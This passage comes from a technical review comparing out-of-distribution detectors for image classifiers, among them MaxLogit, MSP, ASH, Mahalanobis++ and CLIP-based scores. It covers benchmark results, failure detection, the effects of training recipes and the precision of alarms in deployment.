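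They also checked whether ImageNet-R is easier to detect only because its images are further from ImageNet. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on photographs containing no people, and divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance. At similar distances, the energy score still separated ImageNet-R from ordinary ID images better than it separated ImageNet-OOD from them. For MSP, the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that scores based on the level of the logits respond to style, although distance in one network's features is only a rough measure of how unusual an image looks.

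The test on untrained networks is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues computed seven detectors' scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so they expected an AUROC of about 50% on every set. The detectors scored blurred images as unfamiliar, noisy images as familiar, and ImageNet-R images as somewhat familiar. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50%.

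The result shows that these scores can respond to simple properties of an image, such as sharpness, even in an untrained network. But almost any function of the pixels will give different values for blurred and sharp photographs, so failing the test doesn't prove that a detector is useless on a trained network. Untrained networks also made ImageNet-R look familiar, whereas trained ones make it look unfamiliar, so the bias of the random weights can't simply carry over. The test is more informative about ImageNet-OOD itself, because a result near 50% suggests that its images have much the same low-level properties as ImageNet's, as Yang and colleagues intended.

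Zhang and colleagues extended the standard benchmark to include altered images, and call this full-spectrum detection. They add images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected version of the validation set) to the ordinary ID images, and leave the OOD sets unchanged. With a ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. Most other detectors also lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. MOS, which trains the network with classes arranged in broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

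A blurry image of a dog still shows a dog, which is one reason to count it as ID. Zhang and colleagues add that if a system refuses to classify whatever its detector flags, flagging blurry dogs makes it reject images the network could recognise.

A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all of the combined ID images, but the ResNet-50 classified only 54% of them correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. Nearly half of the accepted images would therefore have wrong labels. Full-spectrum detection tests more strictly whether a detector responds to new classes, but a high score doesn't make the classifier's output safe to use.

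### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

If the purpose is to prevent errors, one can count them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend doing this with AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. The system ranks the images by score and accepts the top one, then the top two, and so on until it accepts all of them. AURC is the error rate among the accepted images, averaged over these steps, so lower is better. In the example with the malamute, where a new-class image always counts as an error, MSP's error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 and 1/2, which average 24.7%. MaxLogit's average is 28.9%. AURC also reflects any effect that a detector's training has on the classifier's accuracy, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors to begin with.

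The table shows some of Jaeger and colleagues' results for convolutional networks. The camera-trap images come from iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. In the tests with new classes, the researchers left out the ID images that the network misclassified, so that the result would measure the detection of new classes.

| Test | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap images, ordinary test | 6.2% | 9.0% |
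| Camera-trap images, with held-out classes | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 28.9% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as new classes | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers as new classes | 42.9% | 42.1% |

MaxLogit was slightly better in the last two tests and worse in the others. Across the study, MSP or a version of it averaged over dropout was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Misclassified ID images can't have caused MaxLogit's small gains on CIFAR-10, so the explanation from ImageNet-OOD doesn't cover every setting. The evidence from OpenImage-O also supports this.

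Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds softmax probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1. If only one rival class matters, logit leads of 18 and 25 both give exactly 1, so MSP can't rank the two images. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting misclassified images from 85.9% to 94.9%. MaxLogit doesn't use softmax, so part of its apparent advantage over MSP on very confident networks could come from this rounding. The effect was tiny for the convolutional networks, and it probably doesn't explain the ImageNet-OOD results.

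Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) go further in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, arguing that OOD detection is only a stand-in for catching errors. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the classifier gets it wrong. This can be checked for every labelled image, whereas it is often unclear whether an image is out-of-distribution. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious step at which the images became OOD.

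Their other objection applies even if everyone agrees which images are OOD. A perfect new-class detector accepts every image of a known class, so with an ImageNet classifier that is 76% accurate, it would let through a wrong label for 24% of those images. Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors on 54 combinations of small-image dataset, type of change and network. They concluded that excellent OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that OOD tests don't reliably identify the detector that catches the most errors.

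Failure detection results still depend on how many new objects, corrupted images and ordinary mistakes the experimenter includes, and the ImageNet-OOD figures show how much that mix can affect them. Failure detection also makes sense only if the goal is to act on the classifier's answer.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no change of score or benchmark will solve the problem. Training rewards a classifier for telling the known classes apart, and the features that do this may be useless for recognising anything else. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks.

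They then argue that logit scores measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. A detector should estimate whether an image comes from a different distribution, but MSP, MaxLogit and energy reflect how clearly the image fits one of the known labels. ImageNet photographs that need several labels are ID but ambiguous, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. The scores could also hardly tell ID images from the striped patterns in Textures, which are OOD but clearly fit a known label.

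Li and colleagues also measured FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, for 14 networks and three OOD sets. It averaged more than 60% for each logit score. How MaxLogit compared with MSP depended on the test set. On a ResNet-50, MaxLogit accepted fewer Textures images than MSP (54% compared with 66%) but more ImageNet-OOD images (80% compared with 77%).

The last part of the argument is that the usual remedies leave the mismatch in place:

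- **Training on outliers.** On CIFAR-10, this improved detection on most of the new-class sets but lowered accuracy on altered images by more than 10 points.
- **An extra "other" class.** A network with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "other" could reject bottles and cans. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes.
- **Uncertainty about the network's weights.** This shrinks as the training data grows, even though unfamiliar objects don't become any rarer.
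- **Larger networks.** Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on real examples of ID and OOD features to estimate the best result that any detector could get from them. Even with a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, it fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

Modelling the ID images directly doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is OOD depend on a ratio:

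$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x\mid \mathrm{ID})}$$

A model of ID images supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Both ID and OOD values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the ID mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2. A perfect model of the ID values assigns 2 and −2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is about 86%. A model that wrongly puts the ID mean far below zero detects OOD values better, with an AUROC of about 92%, because it assigns lower likelihoods to higher values.

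Much of this is right, but it proves less than the title suggests. A score that measures label uncertainty can still be good evidence that an image belongs to a new class. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP ranks four out of five pairs correctly, which would be impossible if label uncertainty were unrelated to new classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally helps and that detection tends to improve with classification accuracy. The networks that fail worst in their examples were trained on only two or three classes, which does little to encourage varied features. The example of the two normal distributions also depends on knowing where the OOD values lie. If they were around −2 instead, the badly wrong model would do far worse than chance.

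Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. The linear classifier isn't a true upper limit, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that it can't. The striped images are a poor example of unfamiliar things, since some of them show zebras, a known class. Flaws in a benchmark can look like a basic failure of detection. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a case in which removing a class the classifier was trained on from the supposed OOD data raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

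No detector trained only on familiar images can guarantee good results on every kind of unfamiliar image, because it has to rely on some assumption about how the two differ. MaxLogit relies on the assumption that unfamiliar images contain fewer features of any known class. This is often true, but a sketch of a dog also contains fewer of these features, even though dogs are a known class.

### Three reasons to want a detector

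New-class detection matters when the goal is to collect new classes. A naturalist sorting thousands of wildlife photographs, for example, may want to find species the classifier doesn't know so that people can name them and add them to the training data. Flagging a malamute that the classifier mistook for a husky would only waste the labellers' time. MaxLogit's tendency to give such images a high score therefore helps, and a detector that ignores blur and changes of style would help too. Results on ImageNet-OOD suggest that MaxLogit's advantage over MSP will be small if the new species are close relatives of known ones.

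In a clinic that uses a classifier to help with diagnoses, however, a confident wrong answer does the same harm whether the disease was missing from the training data or merely resembles another one. MSP is the better starting point here, because the clinic also needs to know when an image is ambiguous between known classes. An operator can also get both MSP and MaxLogit from the same logits with almost no extra computation. An image with a high MaxLogit and a low MSP could go to someone who can choose between the known classes, and an image that is low on both could go to someone looking for new ones.

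The third reason is to notice that the environment has changed. A camera may have a dirty lens, or a hospital may have bought a new scanner. The classes are the same and many of the labels may still be correct, but the people responsible would want to know before accuracy falls. For this purpose a detector should respond to altered images, and the evidence suggests that MaxLogit is more sensitive to them than MSP. A low score on one image could be due to a dirty lens or a strange object, so it makes more sense to watch the scores of many consecutive images. Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition that suits this purpose, in which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses.

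Safety engineers increasingly treat these as separate jobs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of monitor for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft is within the conditions the system was designed for, such as the permitted weather and position, often using other instruments. The second looks for images that fall within those conditions but are unlike the training data. The third looks for signs that the model's answer is wrong. Under this scheme, if the system was designed only for clear weather, the first monitor is responsible for detecting fog, so detection doesn't have to rely on a drop in the maximum logit.

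## Does the maximum logit hold up against newer detectors and models?

Researchers have published dozens of post-hoc detectors since Hendrycks and colleagues compared MaxLogit with MSP. Rozumnyi and colleagues sort 21 of them by what each detector uses from the network. Some use only the logits, while others reshape the activations in the penultimate layer, measure distances between feature vectors, or combine features with logits.

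A ResNet-50's logits hold less information than its features. The network reduces an image to 2,048 features and computes 1,000 logits from them in one linear step, so at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space have no effect on any logit. An unfamiliar object can shift the features a long way in those directions without changing MaxLogit, MSP or the energy score. A mid-sized Vision Transformer (ViT-B) has only 768 features, fewer than there are classes, so its logits normally determine the features completely. With that network, MaxLogit loses information only because it keeps just one of the 1,000 logits.

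### What the newer scores compute

Of the logit scores, GEN beats MaxLogit most often. It computes a generalised entropy over the most probable classes, so it also accounts for how the classes ranked below the first share the probability. LogitGap does something similar with the logits themselves.

The reshaping detectors build on an observation behind ReAct that unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally strong activations. ReAct caps activations at a limit taken from the training images and then computes the energy score. ASH removes most of the weaker activations and rescales the rest, while SCALE rescales all of them.

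Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a close relative of SCALE that is easy to follow step by step. It adds up all the features of an image, divides by the sum of the strongest few per cent, and squares the result:

$$S(x) = \left(\frac{\sum_{i} h_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{top}} h_i}\right)^2$$

It then multiplies every logit by S(x) and computes the energy score. Suppose a familiar image has ten features with values 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and an unfamiliar one has 8, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Both sets add up to 20, but the two largest values add up to 6 for the familiar image and 14 for the unfamiliar one, so S is 11.1 for the familiar image and 2.0 for the unfamiliar one. If both images have a largest logit of 9, MaxLogit can't separate them, but after scaling, the largest logit is 100 for the familiar image and about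 18 for the unfamiliar one. Scaling doesn't change the predicted class because it multiplies all of an image's logits by the same factor.

ViM combines information from an image's features and its logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them, and treats that amount as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. This lets it use some of the directions that ordinary logits miss.

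### Distance, and why feature length spoils it

The simplest distance detector finds the training images whose features are nearest to those of the new image. The Mahalanobis distance uses the class averages instead. If μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c, and Σ is a single covariance matrix that describes how features vary around their class means, the score of an image with features h is

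$$s_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The formula measures familiarity well if each class's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and all classes vary in the same way.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) checked these assumptions and found that many networks violate them badly. In a SwinV2-B transformer, feature vector lengths varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether they were ID or OOD.

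For example, suppose a class mean is (10, 0) and all directions vary equally, so the matrix has no effect. A very clear ID image has features (16, 1), and an OOD image has features (6, 4). Their squared distances from the mean are 37 and 32, so the OOD image counts as more familiar, even though the ID image's features point in almost exactly the same direction as the mean.

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. In the example, the ID image becomes (0.998, 0.062) and the OOD image (0.832, 0.555). Their squared distances from the class mean at (1, 0) are 0.004 and 0.34, so the OOD image is correctly placed farther away.

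With the SwinV2-B, normalising the features lowered FPR95 on NINCO (the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images) from 58.2% to 31.3%. The older distance also failed to reject many synthetic images, such as plain single-colour ones, because they activate few features and so have short vectors. It failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 such tests with three different networks, while Mahalanobis++ failed none. Normalising doesn't help every network. It raised FPR95 on NINCO from 31.3% to 35.7% for one ViT whose feature lengths were already well-behaved.

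### Results on an ordinary ResNet-50

OpenOOD v1.5 provides the standard comparison. The table shows the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 trained with the original procedure, which has 76% accuracy.

| Detector | What it uses | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Logits | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| MSP with a fitted temperature | Logits | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| MaxLogit | Logits | 76.5% | 89.6% |
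| ReAct | Reshaped activations | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | Reshaped activations | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | Mixture | 72.1% | 92.7% |

MaxLogit is out of date on the far-OOD sets, where it is about 6 points behind ASH. On the near-OOD sets, it is only 1.7 points behind, and even MSP does slightly better than MaxLogit after dividing the logits by a constant fitted on ID images. ViM and the distance detectors did worse than plain MSP on the near-OOD sets.

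AugMix, a training method that blends several altered copies of each image, further raised ASH's near-OOD score from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best in the study. It raised MSP's score by only 1.5 points, so using AugMix and ASH together improved on MSP by more than the sum of their separate gains.

ASH does not lead on every benchmark. Its near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 was 75.3%, below MaxLogit's 87.5%. On ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs show new classes but otherwise look familiar, Yang and colleagues found that a version of ASH did no better than MSP. An error in Djurisic and colleagues' version of the OpenOOD results may mislead readers who compare tables. The row labelled "Mahalanobis" has near-OOD and far-OOD scores of 76.5% and 89.6%, which match MaxLogit's.

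### Results on stronger networks

The results change with newer networks. Müller and Hein tested 44 of them on the five OpenOOD test sets. The table gives the average FPR95 on the near-OOD sets and on the far-OOD sets for three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The last column gives the overall average for all 44 networks.

| Detector | ConvNeXtV2-B, near | ConvNeXtV2-B, far | SwinV2-B, near | SwinV2-B, far | DeiT3-B, near | DeiT3-B, far | All 44 networks |
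|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.8% | 26.9% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 52.7% |
| MaxLogit | 41.5% | 20.7% | 45.6% | 28.4% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| GEN | 41.0% | 17.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 53.4% | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| ReAct | 38.8% | 18.7% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 57.4% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.0% | 18.6% | 69.8% | 20.2% | 63.2% | 24.8% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 37.3% | 12.4% | 63.1% | 17.5% | 65.5% | 24.9% | 41.9% |
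| Mahalanobis | 42.1% | 13.7% | 69.8% | 22.7% | 62.7% | 24.6% | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.7% | 11.9% | 46.7% | 13.3% | 50.8% | 20.2% | 34.9% |

When results were averaged over the five test sets, Mahalanobis++ beat MaxLogit on all 44 networks, by a mean of 14 points. On NINCO, the cleanest of the sets, it won on 43. The inventors of Mahalanobis++ ran this comparison, but Rozumnyi and colleagues later found the method to be the best of 21 detectors on NINCO with EVA-02, the network that did best on most of the older sets in their tests.

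With the SwinV2-B, MaxLogit wins narrowly on near-OOD data only because of SSB-hard. It accepted 52.6% of that set, compared with 62.0% for Mahalanobis++, but about 42% of the images in SSB-hard contain a training class. On NINCO, Mahalanobis++ did better, accepting 31.3% of the images compared with MaxLogit's 38.6%.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues examined individual NINCO classes with a pretrained transformer, MaxLogit's gain over MSP came from the easier classes, while the distance methods gained on easy and hard classes alike. In Müller and Hein's results for one such ViT, MSP accepted 56.8% of NINCO images as in-distribution, MaxLogit 45.4% and the Mahalanobis distance 31.3%. So there is little reason to expect much from MaxLogit on near relatives of known classes, the hardest part of the task, even when its average looks good.

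MaxLogit also did worse than MSP on 11 of the 44 networks. Ten of those 11, including the three ordinary ResNets and all three EfficientNets, were among the 20 networks listed without extra pretraining data, and only one was among the other 24. MaxLogit still did better than MSP on average, but someone who picks a network trained only on ImageNet-1K shouldn't assume it will do better.

### Why the ranking changes with the network

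The architecture is part of the reason. A ResNet sets negative values to zero before averaging them into features, so every feature is zero or positive, and a large one means some pattern is strongly present. A transformer's features can also be negative, so a rule like ASH, which keeps only the largest values, may throw away useful evidence. ASH accepted 90.7% of OOD images on average over the 44 networks, compared with 95% for a random score. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that ASH and ReAct, their two best detectors on a ResNet-50, got much worse on transformers.

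But training alone can reverse the ranking. Müller and Hein's collection includes two ResNet-50s trained very differently. One has an accuracy of 80.9%, which suggests a modern training recipe. The other was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The figures are FPR95 averaged over the five sets.

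| Detector | ResNet-50, 80.9% accuracy | ResNet-50, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| MaxLogit | 75.8% | 48.4% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
| ReAct | 99.4% | 42.1% |
| ASH | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 44.5% |

ASH is the best detector on the second network but one of the worse ones on the first. The plain Mahalanobis distance is the best on the first network and useless on the second. Energy and MaxLogit were nearly tied on older networks but are 20 points apart on the first network.

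*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. The OOD images came from the usual near-OOD and far-OOD sets, plus handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images. The pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone. Only the kind of OOD image explained more, at 34%.

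In this study, detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, about 76%, and then got slightly worse as newer recipes raised accuracy further. This contradicts the once-common assumption that a more accurate classifier also gives better detection. Most of the networks below that level had adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered images and usually lowers accuracy. The decline above it was small on average (a rank correlation of −0.08), but pronounced for ReAct and SCALE and almost absent for GEN.

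SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks. Krumpl and colleagues retuned its settings for each network with a held-out sample of ID and OOD images, which may be why it did so much better than ASH did in Müller and Hein's tests. GRAM, a detector from 2020 that compares statistics from many layers with those of the training images, ranked second. It did poorly in OpenOOD v1.5, with an AUROC of 61.7% on near-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation, and two of their four categories of OOD images look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so GRAM may not rank as high on new kinds of animal or furniture.

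They also separated the ID images that each network classified correctly from those it misclassified. MSP's AUROC against OOD images fell from 90.7% for the correctly classified images to 67.7% for the misclassified ones. For nearest neighbours it fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%, and for GRAM it didn't fall at all. MaxLogit's advantage over MSP on ImageNet-OOD came from ranking misclassified images higher, and these detectors do this to a much greater degree. As a result, they are bad at detecting the classifier's mistakes, with GRAM's AUROC for that task at 50.0%.

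### Predicting the best detector from the features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to use the shape of a network's features to predict which detectors suit it. They measured neural collapse, which well-trained classifiers tend towards. In a fully collapsed network, all training images of a class have nearly the same features, the class averages are equally far apart, and each class's weight vector points towards that class's average.

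Collapse affects how much the choice of detector matters. If a normalised feature vector and a class average both have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos θ, so the distance shrinks as the cosine grows. When the weight vectors also point at the class averages, ranking images by distance to the nearest average gives the same order as ranking them by largest cosine. Detectors based on logits and on distances can rank images more differently when the network is far from this state, or when the distance gives extra weight to some directions, as Mahalanobis distance does.

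Their experiments used four datasets of small images. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the images became less similar to the training data. With fine-tuned transformers, the best detectors measured how well a few main directions can reproduce an image's features. Detectors that compare an image with class averages or decision boundaries performed better as collapse increased.

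Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a network without any OOD images from it. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to a different architecture, ResNet-18. The gap to the best possible detector was 55 to 80% smaller for the shortlist than for the strongest single detector used everywhere. However, this gap is calculated using the shortlist's best member, and an operator without OOD images would still have to choose among the members. The method needs a similar test on classifiers with a thousand classes before anyone relies on it there.

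### How training can flatten the largest logit

Label smoothing is the clearest case of a popular technique that hurts MaxLogit. In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct class is 1. Label smoothing typically takes 0.1 of that and divides it equally among all classes. With 1,000 classes, the target becomes 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

With ordinary targets, a bigger lead for the correct class always lowers the loss. With smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when softmax gives exactly the target probabilities, which requires a lead of

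$$\log\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

over the other classes. If the other logits are all equal, a lead of 9.1 gives a loss of 1.01 and a lead of 15 gives 1.50. Training therefore pulls a very clear photograph of a dog back from 15 towards 9.1. It exerts no such pull on photographs of violins, because none are in the training set. If a violin's largest logit was already about 9, MaxLogit can no longer tell the two apart.

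The gradients show the same effect. For one training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k minus the target for that class. If the top class is correct, smoothing lowers its target from 1 to 0.9001, which adds a downward push of 0.0999 to the largest logit. If the top class is wrong, smoothing raises its target from 0 to 0.0001, which barely changes the push on the largest logit. Smoothing therefore suppresses the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, identify this as the reason label smoothing makes a classifier's mistakes harder to reject. They found this problem across a range of large-scale tasks and architectures, and could undo it by normalising the logits after training.

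Their experiments concern mistakes on known classes, so a similar effect on new classes is an inference. It should hold if unfamiliar images resemble the hard training images, as Vaze and colleagues suggested.

Other techniques that blur the labels seem to have a related effect. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and divides the label accordingly. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation of this kind compresses the features and narrows the distribution of the largest logits, so the values for ID and OOD images overlap more. A newer training recipe from TorchVision, a widely used software library, had the same effect. This probably explains much of MaxLogit's poor performance on the more accurate ResNet-50. A published MaxLogit result for one ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guide to how MaxLogit will perform on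 another, unless both were trained with the same recipe.

### Class names in place of trained weights

Image-text models such as CLIP can classify images without a trained last layer. They turn images and text into vectors of length 1, and training on captioned images from the web makes the vectors of matching pairs point in similar directions. To build a classifier, one writes a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and uses its text vector t_k as the weight vector. The logit is the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors, times a constant.

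MaxLogit becomes the largest of these similarities. The standard alternative, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies softmax first:

$$s_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{\cos(x,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(x,t_j)/\tau}}$$

This is MSP with a temperature τ, the score that generally beat MaxLogit in the CLIP experiments of Liang and colleagues. Suppose there are 20 classes, and a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.15 to each other class, while an OOD image has 0.28 to one class and 0.25 to each of the others. The plain maximum ranks the OOD image as slightly more familiar. With τ = 0.01, MCM gives the dog a score of nearly 1 and the OOD image a score of 0.51.

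Liang and colleagues also prove that their LogitGap score does at least as well as MCM if the temperature is above 2(K − 1), or 1,998 for K = 1,000 classes. The theorem matters little in practice, because softmax is almost flat at such temperatures and MCM ranks images in nearly the same order as LogitGap.

The text vectors, rather than the image-text pretraining, seem to weaken MaxLogit. Four of Müller and Hein's 44 networks started as image-text models and were then trained with an ordinary classifier for ImageNet-1K. MaxLogit beat MSP on all four, by 4 to 5 points of FPR95. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried seven logit scores on Fi-ImageNet-1K with eight image-text models that had no such extra training, and MaxLogit was never the best.

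A bigger improvement comes from negative labels, the added names that Rozumnyi and colleagues also used on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The original method, NegLabel, takes thousands of words from WordNet that are as unlike the class names as possible. The table compares these words with GPT-5.4's lists of close relatives on other test sets, using FPR95 averaged over the eight models. In the last column, the added names are the true names of the things in the test set, which no real detector would have.

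| Test set | MCM, no added names | WordNet words | GPT-5.4 names | Both | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |
| Textures | 55.3% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 67.9% | 7.5% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 78.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7% | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |

The general words almost solve the plant test, presumably because WordNet is full of plant names. They don't improve detection on ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are closely related to the training classes. On Textures, every list of added names made detection worse. An added name can also match ID images, which lowers their scores. The operator must then lower the threshold to keep accepting them, and so accepts more OOD images too.

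Results also vary when a language model supplies the names. EOE, an earlier method, asks one for plausible outlier classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the request 30 times, EOE's FPR95 on NINCO averaged 46.8%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In both methods, the language model only suggests names, and the image-text model detects the outliers.

Image-text models aren't ahead overall. On NINCO, the eight supervised networks in the same study averaged 27.9% with the best detector for each, compared with 40.7% for the best list of names. Using the test results to choose each detector makes the supervised networks look better than they are, but probably not by 13 points. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar division when they compared a CLIP model with an ImageNet classifier of the same size. CLIP did much better on far-OOD images, but neither model was clearly better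 on near-OOD ones.

### What is unfamiliar to a model that has seen almost everything?

CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, which probably included most of the kinds of objects in these test sets. "Out-of-distribution" therefore means something different for CLIP than for a classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K. If a violin-like instrument is not among the classifier's training classes, it also rarely appears in the training images. For CLIP, an image is OOD only relative to the list of class names the user writes, and adding the object's name to that list makes the image ID without any training.

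The last column of the table shows that the models accepted only 5.3% of NINCO when given the right names. The main obstacle, as on Fi-ImageNet-1K, is therefore knowing which names to add. Solving that problem would help anyone who wants to keep a classifier to its own task. But a good score on such a test doesn't measure how the model would treat an object that was also absent from its training data, such as a product first made after the data was collected.

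The same doubt applies to supervised networks with broad pretraining. In Müller and Hein's tests, an EVA-02 pretrained on a large merged collection of images had the best result, an average FPR95 of 17.7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that larger pretraining sets generally help, especially with detectors that use the features, and that the type of pretraining matters a lot. They also checked for overlap with ImageNet-21K and found no clear advantage on the overlapping classes. This is mildly reassuring, but it only covers a dataset whose class list is public. An equivalent check for web-scale collections would require searching the training images.

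Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, beat the supervised network of the same size on every kind of OOD image when it had a linear classifier on top. Its training didn't include the names of the OOD classes, so labels can't explain its advantage, but its training images may well have included similar objects.

### Where MaxLogit is still the right baseline

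If the training images are available, Mahalanobis++ is the better default for a modern ImageNet classifier. It has no settings to tune, and after one pass through the training set it stores only the class means and one matrix. For a ResNet-50, that is about 6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes. A nearest-neighbour detector that keeps the features of all 1.2 million training images needs about 10 gigabytes. Storing features of individual images is also a privacy risk, because an attacker may be able to use the features to learn about the images.

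However, as Djurisic and colleagues point out, people often have a trained network without its training data. MaxLogit then has an advantage because it needs no training images, OOD images or tuning, and it adds almost nothing to the classifier's running time or memory use. An operator needs only some ordinary ID images to choose a threshold. GEN is a strong alternative, although its user must choose two settings. It needs no training images either, and it had a lower FPR95 than MaxLogit on 35 of Müller and Hein's 44 networks. Most of the other nine were plain ViTs.

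MaxLogit is also a useful baseline for new detectors, since any detector that stores data or needs tuning should at least beat it. The comparison should also include MSP, since a detector may beat MaxLogit on a network trained with label smoothing or MixUp only because that training weakened MaxLogit.

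## What do benchmark scores leave out about real use?

Benchmark designers choose how many OOD images to include, and they usually include many. The near-OOD test for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 has more OOD images than ID images. A deployed classifier may receive one OOD image in a thousand, or fewer, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

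Suppose 1,000 images in a stream of one million are OOD, and the operator sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. At that threshold, the best supervised detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues found for Fi-ImageNet-1K, their set of hard cases from ImageNet's own validation images, accepts 64.4% of OOD images, so it would catch 356 of the 1,000. It would also flag 5% of the 999,000 ID images, producing 49,950 false alarms. Only about 0.7% of the flagged images would be OOD.

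In general, suppose a share π of the images is OOD, and the detector flags a share t of the OOD images and a share f of the ID images. The precision, which is the share of alarms that are right, is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table keeps t at 35.6% and f at 5% and changes only the rarity.

| OOD images | Caught, per million images | False alarms, per million images | Alarms that are right |
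|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 178,000 | 25,000 | 88% |
| 1 in 10 | 35,600 | 45,000 | 44% |
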